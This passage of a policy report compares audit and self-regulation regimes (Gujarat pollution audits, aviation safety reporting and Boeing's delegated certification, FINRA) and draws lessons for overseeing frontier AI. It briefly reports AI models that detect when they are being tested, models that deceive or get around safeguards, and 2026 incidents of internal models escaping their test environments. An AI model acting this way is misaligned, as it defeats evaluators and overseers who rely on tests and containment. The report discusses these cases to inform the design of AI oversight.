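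Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. As Hausman did for reactors, they compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other plants after certification became compulsory. They used instrumental variables to account for differences between companies that choose to join and those that don't. Certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

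These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they show that adding an outside check to a weak scheme can change little. One possible reason is that certifiers who examine a management system check a company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still have high emissions. Another is that certifiers may go easy on the companies that hire them. The studies of Responsible Care cannot separate these explanations. An experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay the people who check them.

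### How auditors in Gujarat were paid to look away

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that government inspections were not controlling pollution and ordered the dirtier plants to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, whose team visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

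The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their licences every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. These rules did not make the reports reliable. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. The regulator assumed that the reports were inaccurate and barely read them.

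*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest continued as before.

| | Usual system | New system |
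|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checks the auditor | In practice, almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% of readings |
| What an accurate report earns | Nothing extra | From the second year, up to 52,500 rupees, against 35,000 for the least accurate auditors |

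The changes supported one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some checking. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. The fee also had to cover the cost of the work, which the researchers put at about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile factory.

The colleges visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Near the end of the second year, the researchers ordered the same checks at some of the plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes under both systems.

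The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% fell in that range and 59% broke the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to be legal but not so low that they would arouse suspicion.

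Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still recorded more readings just under the limit than the colleges did, so some false reporting continued.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore came from changing who assigned and paid the auditors, not from hiring more honest people. This is the most useful result for anyone designing an audit system, because a rule that demanded honest auditors or banned dishonest ones would not have addressed the problem.

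### From truthful reports to cleaner plants

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, according to a separate survey the researchers arranged about six months after the last audits. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary between plants, was very large. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, nearly seven times the legal limit of 30.

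Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because some plants were so far above the limits that a cut of this size would not bring them into compliance. A plant at the average level for organic waste, 191 milligrams per litre, could cut its discharge by 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams per litre, and would still be at more than four times the legal limit.

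The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it usually sent a letter or a citation. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore mattered most to plants that had been hiding extreme pollution. Managers had good reason to take the threat seriously, since the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

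The estimate is not very precise. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

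The trial also cannot show which of the four changes caused the effects, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They have some evidence about the accuracy bonus. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump elsewhere. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the people who repeat the readings start to collude with the auditors.

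Some readers thought the result was obvious. The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man" and said that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. Public works are an easier case, though, because the government pays for the building as well as the audit. Few people would expect auditors to be strict with the clients who choose them, but most industries still let clients choose. Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor, and they point out that company audits and credit ratings work in much the same way as the old system.

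In 2012 Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, a preset fee and repeat checks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes these changes as part of what the researchers had tested. Neither source lists the accuracy bonus among the changes.

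### What this means for auditors of AI

Most current plans for auditing AI companies resemble the old system in Gujarat. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors. California's new law has rules against conflicts of interest, though Gujarat had such rules too. The trial suggests that audits would be more effective if someone other than the company chose and paid the auditor, and if somebody else repeated a sample of the auditor's tests.

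Repeating a test might be easier for AI than for a factory. A factory's smoke and waste water vary from day to day, whereas a second team could run the same test on the same version of a model if the company gave it access. But that team could confirm only the score. AI has no agreed measure of danger, while everyone in Gujarat agreed on what a milligram of particles was.

Advance notice also weakens audits. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day, so it mattered that the colleges arrived unannounced. Testers can't easily surprise an AI company if they need its permission to reach an unreleased model, and some models can detect a test even without advance notice.

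Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can test frontier models, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields for that reason. They also note that having only a few large auditors and rating agencies did not keep reports reliable in American financial markets, although a small group of well-known auditors might care more about its reputation.

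Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the law set a limit and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. AI companies often set their own limits, and in many places no authority could stop them from releasing a model that failed an audit. An industry body could pool its members' fees and assign the auditors, so that no single company could choose a lenient one. But if the companies jointly controlled the pool, they could still drop an auditor they all found too strict.

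## Aviation: shared safety data and certification delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft model or stop an airline from flying, the kind of authority that made Gujarat's audits effective. But the FAA depends on the companies it regulates for much of its information. Airline staff report their own mistakes, and aircraft makers' employees approve parts of their employers' designs on the FAA's behalf. Reporting has probably made flying safer, while delegated approval contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both arrangements operated under the same regulator, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

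### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Near misses can warn of danger only if people report them. Often only the crew knows about a mistake, and a pilot who admits to one could lose their licence. NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 to reduce that risk. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and its staff remove identifying details before sharing the contents. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly, but not for a crime or a deliberate violation.

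In the late 1990s the FAA began further programmes for airline employees. Its *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example of what it learns from them. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported the mistake. The crew told investigators that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had kept quiet, the next crew might have made the same mistake. The FAA still takes legal action over reckless behaviour, flagrant violations and refusal to correct a problem.

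Hazards that recur across many airlines are harder to spot because each airline sees only a few cases. In January 1997 the airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union founded a joint safety team, as Bozin recounts in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. Later that year the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which looks for common hazards and recommends remedies. By 2018 CAST had access to pooled data from operators accounting for 99% of American commercial airline operations and had adopted more than 100 safety measures.

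One of these measures dealt with false alarms from terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that some alerts seemed wrong or overcautious and that pilots were starting to disregard them. Analysts used the pooled data to find what triggered alerts when aircraft were in no danger. CAST then developed two remedies, and pilots reported fewer false alarms.

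Airlines adopt CAST's remedies voluntarily, but the FAA expects them to assess the risks CAST identifies. FAA inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't done so.

### How much safer did this make flying?

In 1997 two national commissions recommended an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. The government's target, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, was 80% fewer fatal accidents per million flight hours by 2007. The FAA now cites a different measure, fatality risk, which it says fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. In its usual form this is

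risk per flight = Σ (people killed ÷ people on board) ÷ number of flights,

where the sum covers every accident. A crash that kills 50 of the 100 people on board therefore counts as half a planeload.

Such rates are based on small numbers, so one bad crash can transform a year's figures. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads in 23 years, or about 0.6 planeloads a year. US airlines had one death in 1998, 531 in 2001 (the year of the September 11 hijackings) and three in 2008, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*. Deaths were higher in 2008 than in 1998, so the 83% figure must rest on something other than a simple comparison of deaths in those two years.

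Accident counts over longer periods are more reliable, and they confirm that safety improved. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, counted 71 fatal airline accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017.

CAST was only one possible cause. The FAA also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". For example, federal rules required airlines to have terrain warning equipment in the same period. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) wrote that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever flown into the ground under its pilots' control. Shared data helped reduce its false alarms, but engineers had already invented the device.

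Flying was also getting safer everywhere. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight has fallen by about half in each decade for five decades. Suppose that American risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 without CAST. It would then have stood at 50% of its starting level, whereas the FAA's figure implies 17%. Everything that was special to the United States in those years, CAST included, would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining risk:

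1 − 0.17/0.50 = 0.66.

This is only a rough guide, because American airlines started from a different level of safety and CAST's ideas may have spread abroad. There is also no good comparison group of American airlines outside the scheme, the same problem as with INPO. The false-alarm case is more convincing than the 83% figure because we can trace it from the reports to the remedy to a measured result.

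### How Boeing came to approve its own software

An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets federal standards, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA has let qualified private individuals do part of this work for more than 50 years. In 2005 it expanded the practice by letting manufacturers run units of their own employees who act for the FAA. These employees were meant to check familiar or low-risk features, while the FAA examined anything new or critical to safety.

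The 737 MAX, a new version of a 1967 jet, did not follow that plan. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and positioned differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high,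 MCAS would push it down, possibly repeatedly.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. They had no legal duty to tell the agency, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

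Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

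In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, which could move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version. The Columbian reports that an earlier analysis, which never reached the FAA, had classed a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to matter.

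The FAA had reserved the right to review MCAS, but it handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA engineer who recommended this did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The FAA's flight-test staff did know, as American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had failed to submit documents about the change, and the FAA had failed to share what some of its staff knew.

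In June 2016 another of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns after a test flight, including the danger of a faulty sensor. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA, which certified the aircraft in March 2017.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times. A different crew, who did not know the remedy, crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

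The FAA carried out its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019 but never finalised the resulting document. It also estimated that the MAX carried a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, but left the aircraft in service. On 10 March, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Delegation helps to explain how MCAS entered service, but the FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash.

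Official investigators agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS. An international panel concluded that the agency had delegated too much and that nobody had evaluated the software as a complete system, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It blamed weaknesses in that process, including too little independence for the FAA's representatives at Boeing. The House committee's staff concluded that the system was "fundamentally flawed" because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The international panel preferred improving the system to replacing it.

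The House committee also criticised the FAA for not being independent enough of Boeing. FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another jet, the 787. More government engineers would have helped little if their managers ignored them. In an FAA survey, 43% of safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

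### What Congress changed and what Boeing got back

Congress passed a bipartisan reform law in December 2020, after the investigation described in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the assessment of a critical system. These provisions address what went wrong with MCAS, but as of June 2026, two of the DOT Inspector General's 14 recommendations remained open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to old designs.

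The FAA withdrew only some of Boeing's delegated powers. It took back the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly when it leaves the factory, and are separate from approval of the design.

FAA inspectors missed problems too. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The FAA then capped production, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). Boeing had built the aircraft badly, but for years the FAA itself had issued the final certificate for every new MAX.

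The FAA had considered letting Boeing issue certificates again in 2023. According to the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), the department's watchdog found that officials had no objective criteria for that decision and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The agency was more careful the next time. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, and over eight months the FAA found that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

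The comparison is useful, but we can learn little from it about how Boeing would behave under weaker supervision, because Boeing knew the schedule and the FAA kept inspecting its factories throughout. It also covered only whether Boeing was building aircraft to an approved design, and even a perfectly built MAX in 2018 would have had the dangerous version of MCAS.

### Could the FAA do the work itself?

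The main defence of delegation is that the FAA has too few engineers to manage without it. View from the Wing reports that the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. Even if each FAA engineer could check the work of ten at Boeing, the agency would need ten times as many certification engineers for that company alone. Boeing's engineers also know its designs better than outsiders do, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

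This is a good argument for delegating routine work, but MCAS was new and could move the tail without a pilot's command. It was the kind of system the FAA was supposed to review rather than delegate. A regulator with limited staff can still choose a few critical systems to examine closely. To choose well, it needs to know when a design changes and when a test contradicts the manufacturer's assumptions.

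Shared data adds to what a regulator learns from its own oversight, while delegation replaces some of that oversight. If a pilot doesn't report a mistake, the FAA loses one source of information, but its inspectors still visit the airline. When Boeing employees kept their doubts about MCAS inside the company, the FAA was unlikely to find the problem itself because it had delegated that review to Boeing. The incentives also differed, because a pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection from punishment, whereas an employee who reports a design flaw may delay the employer's most important project. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

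Four of the eight lessons that Simpson and colleagues offer for AI come from voluntary safety measures in aviation. A neutral body could collect reports of near misses from AI companies, which might not want to reveal their faults to rivals. Immunity from penalties would do less to encourage reporting than it does in aviation, because few AI rules yet penalize mistakes of this kind. AI staff may have more to fear from their employers or from lawsuits, and would need protection from those.

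Governments that rely on AI companies to test their own models have the same staffing problem as the FAA and risk responding to it with the same mistake. They could reduce that risk by requiring companies to disclose alarming test results, even those the companies think they can explain. Disclosure need not take much work. Boeing had already recorded its test pilot's ten-second reaction in at least six internal documents and only needed to send the FAA one of them.

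## Securities brokers: FINRA and the plans for private AI regulators

The FAA delegates some of its checking to manufacturers, but it makes the rules and imposes the penalties itself. American stockbroking relies more heavily on private oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that brokerage firms fund, writes rules for those firms, inspects them and can put them out of business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Hassabis, Google and the US Treasury have used FINRA as a model for an AI regulator, so its record is directly relevant to their plans.

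### How FINRA works

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must by law belong to FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers. Compulsory membership makes expulsion a severe penalty, because an expelled brokerage generally has to close. A chemical company that left Responsible Care, by contrast, could go on making chemicals.

Members pay FINRA's running costs through fees. According to FINRA (2026), fines go into a separate account with restrictions on its use, which gives the organisation less reason to punish firms to raise revenue.

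FINRA's examiners look for breaches of its own rules and of federal securities law. A firm that disputes their findings can defend itself before a FINRA hearing panel, then appeal to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA also cannot change its rules alone. In June 2026, its board approved a proposal on remote inspections but still had to file it with the SEC (FINRA, 2026). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does.

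*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) traces how the SEC's control grew. Under a 1934 law, stock exchanges largely governed themselves, and Congress soon extended the approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. Their organisation, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), later became FINRA. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped it would never have to use it. Because self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress gave the SEC wider powers in 1975 to approve rules, review punishments and enforce the law directly.

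### The pricing pattern that outsiders found

NASD's best-known failure came two decades after Congress strengthened its supervisor, and involved Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that NASD owned. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap, called the spread, was their gross profit. In the early 1990s most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle push the spread down to 12.5 cents.

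The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every price is a multiple of a quarter, the spread between the buying and selling prices is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would therefore lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if the spread were one-eighth.

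Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding, which the dealers denied. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper, the two economists and Jeffrey Harris found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began to use odd eighths on 27 May, and that spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. The dealers' costs had not halved overnight, so high costs are a poor explanation for the earlier spreads.

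NASD had the same price data as the economists and far more power to investigate, but it depended on the dealers who profited from the pattern. In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately and that dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including one that gave people from outside the industry a substantial share of its governance. It gave up Nasdaq in 2006 and merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

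Christie and Schultz caught the pattern because they could get the quotes without NASD's permission. AI companies keep most of their test logs and internal incident records private. If an AI regulator were too lenient with its members, academics would be much less likely to notice.

### Brokers who lose one job and find another

FINRA does punish its members. In a typical year it bars or suspends hundreds of brokers, expels a few firms and imposes tens of millions of dollars in fines. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine ever, for failures that included misleading customers and outages that locked them out of their accounts. It also ordered Robinhood to pay customers about $12.6 million. The fine equaled roughly three weeks of the company's 2020 revenue.

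Enforcement totals are hard to interpret, because a fall in fines could mean that brokers became more honest or that FINRA became more lenient. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru instead used FINRA's published disciplinary records to follow individual American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, which included regulatory sanctions and settled customer complaints. At some of the largest firms, the figure was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

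About half of the advisers kept their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more past offenders. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialise in unsophisticated customers, who are unlikely to look up an adviser's record.

The study does not show that FINRA failed to reduce misconduct, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside FINRA. The same difficulty arises with INPO. A permanent ban would also be excessive for many of the offences. But FINRA already had the records that revealed the problem. The economists circulated the first version of their study in 2016, and FINRA's rule allowing it to make firms with unusually many past offenders set money aside did not take effect until 2022. FINRA did at least publish the records, so outsiders could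 study them, whereas INPO keeps its scores secret.

Customers with a claim against a broker usually have to take it to FINRA's own arbitration system rather than a court. According to Mondo Visione's *Public Investors Advocate Bar Association Pans FINRA Notice 26-06 Arbitration Rule Changes* (2026), the association objected in May 2026 to recommendations that it said would make it easier to dismiss claims before a hearing and would shrink the pool of arbitrators. The association's members represent investors in such cases, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

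FINRA is now trying to undo a safeguard that followed the Nasdaq scandal, under which public members outnumber industry members on its board. The board has at least 11 seats for public members, ten for industry and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board with one or two more industry governors than public ones. Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA considers the safeguard less necessary now that it no longer owns Nasdaq. FINRA also points out that its professional staff control enforcement decisions and that its audit committee would keep a public majority.

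FINRA is right that it no longer has that conflict of interest. But the rehiring of dishonest brokers had nothing to do with who owned a stock market, and the industry would gain majorities on the committees on finance and regulatory policy. People who propose a FINRA for AI often cite the public majority as a protection against industry control. Thomas wants independent governors on an AI regulator's board to outnumber industry ones by two or three, and he thinks the board's make-up may be the most important choice in the regulator's design.

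### What Hassabis proposes

Hassabis published his plan for a new AI standards body on 14 July 2026. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". A company with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its home country or whether it let others download the model. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, guard against intruders, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

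The labs would share each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, would measure its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also look for signs that it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. The tests would change about once a quarter at first, and review would become mandatory once the tests had proved reliable. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

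Google had published a similar plan in June. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" and cites as precedents FINRA, state bar associations, and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), said the organization would verify voluntary audits. Hassabis's version is stricter because it would eventually become compulsory.

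A review before release would miss some of the danger. Frazier notes that several incidents in 2026 involved models that companies were using internally and that escaped their test environments. Thomas would therefore apply the safety tests to internal models as well. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want companies to commit to several years of funding and access together, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one after an unwelcome result.

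FINRA's record offers little evidence about the proposed power to coordinate a slowdown, because FINRA disciplines firms that break rules and does not ask its whole membership to do less business. Competitors who agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, and Thomas thinks Congress would have to make an exception for safety coordination. Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, though the decision might cost the companies funding the body billions of dollars.

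Others object to what the body would leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define which problems count as AI problems. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a regulator that studies cyberattacks and biological weapons but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The criticism is fair for a regulator meant to cover all of AI. A body with one narrow task might still do that task well, provided nobody treated its approval as a general certificate of safety.

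### The Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the US government was considering a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Financial firms and AI companies would set safety standards together. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what exactly the SEC would do.

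The plan was partly a response to the government's improvised interventions. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of its models because of export controls, and OpenAI had changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far. Meanwhile, Wall Street firms worried about attacks by hackers using AI.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal. Their support makes an agreement more likely, but companies could welcome a private regulator because they expect it to be lenient, or because they dislike sudden export controls. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, was less enthusiastic about oversight in general. He said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through efforts to require government approval of AI models.

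Consumer and safety groups had the opposite worry. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Steele warns that a badly designed system could entrench a few leading companies and their investors to the public's detriment.

Some conservatives have found the idea awkward. In 2025, the Washington Examiner published an argument that FINRA and similar bodies were opaque and unaccountable and should be abolished. The Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) then argued that a similar body might be the best option for AI because federal rulemaking is too slow.

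Thomas reports that Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be operating by the end of 2026. In early September the administration was still only considering a FINRA-style regulator, and the White House accord that companies signed later that month is voluntary. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring describes many competing AI bills and expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

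### What FINRA has that an AI regulator would lack

FINRA enforces laws that Congress has passed, and the SEC can step in if FINRA does not. A private AI regulator would have no federal law on the safety of frontier models to enforce. The SEC has long experience of supervising private regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack. The SEC's own voluntary programme for supervising investment banks ended in failure in 2008. Thomas would prefer to build a supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that already tests models.

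Thomas thinks some of the work could begin without Congress. The president could use an existing defence law to sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, and federal agencies could buy AI only from those that met the resulting standards. Losing government contracts would be a real penalty, but a company with enough private customers could accept it and release its model anyway, whereas an expelled broker cannot continue in business.

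The Constitution also limits private regulators. Congress can let them help with regulation, but they generally have to remain subordinate to public officials. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its in-house process, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026). A regulator that could block the release of an AI model would invite similar lawsuits from companies with far more money than Alpine.

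Frazier sees a dilemma here. If the government supervises a private regulator loosely, the regulator may be exercising public power unlawfully, but close supervision brings back the delays that private regulation was supposed to avoid. The SEC, for example, can by law take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule. If an AI regulator that updated its tests every quarter had to follow the same process, its next two updates could fall due before the agency had approved the first.

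Frazier suggests faster procedures for technical standards and more thorough ones for decisions that keep a model off the market. Congress could, for example, let new tests take effect as soon as the regulator filed them, as some minor FINRA rules do. Most updates would probably cause no trouble, but a harder test can block a model as effectively as a formal ban, so companies would have good reason to challenge the updates that mattered most.

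He would also divide the work among several private bodies. One that tested for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one that tested for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI set minimum standards for all of them. Specialists might design better tests, but a general-purpose model can pose both kinds of risk, so it would need several approvals. Frazier acknowledges that companies might also try to choose the most lenient body.

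Thomas thinks a private board with fixed terms would be better protected from political pressure than a federal agency, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies and will make industry self-regulation one of the main ways of governing AI in the near term. Both points are reasonable, but they also make it less likely that a private AI regulator would match FINRA's results. It would need one of those same agencies to oversee it, and FINRA needed correction from its own overseer in 1996.

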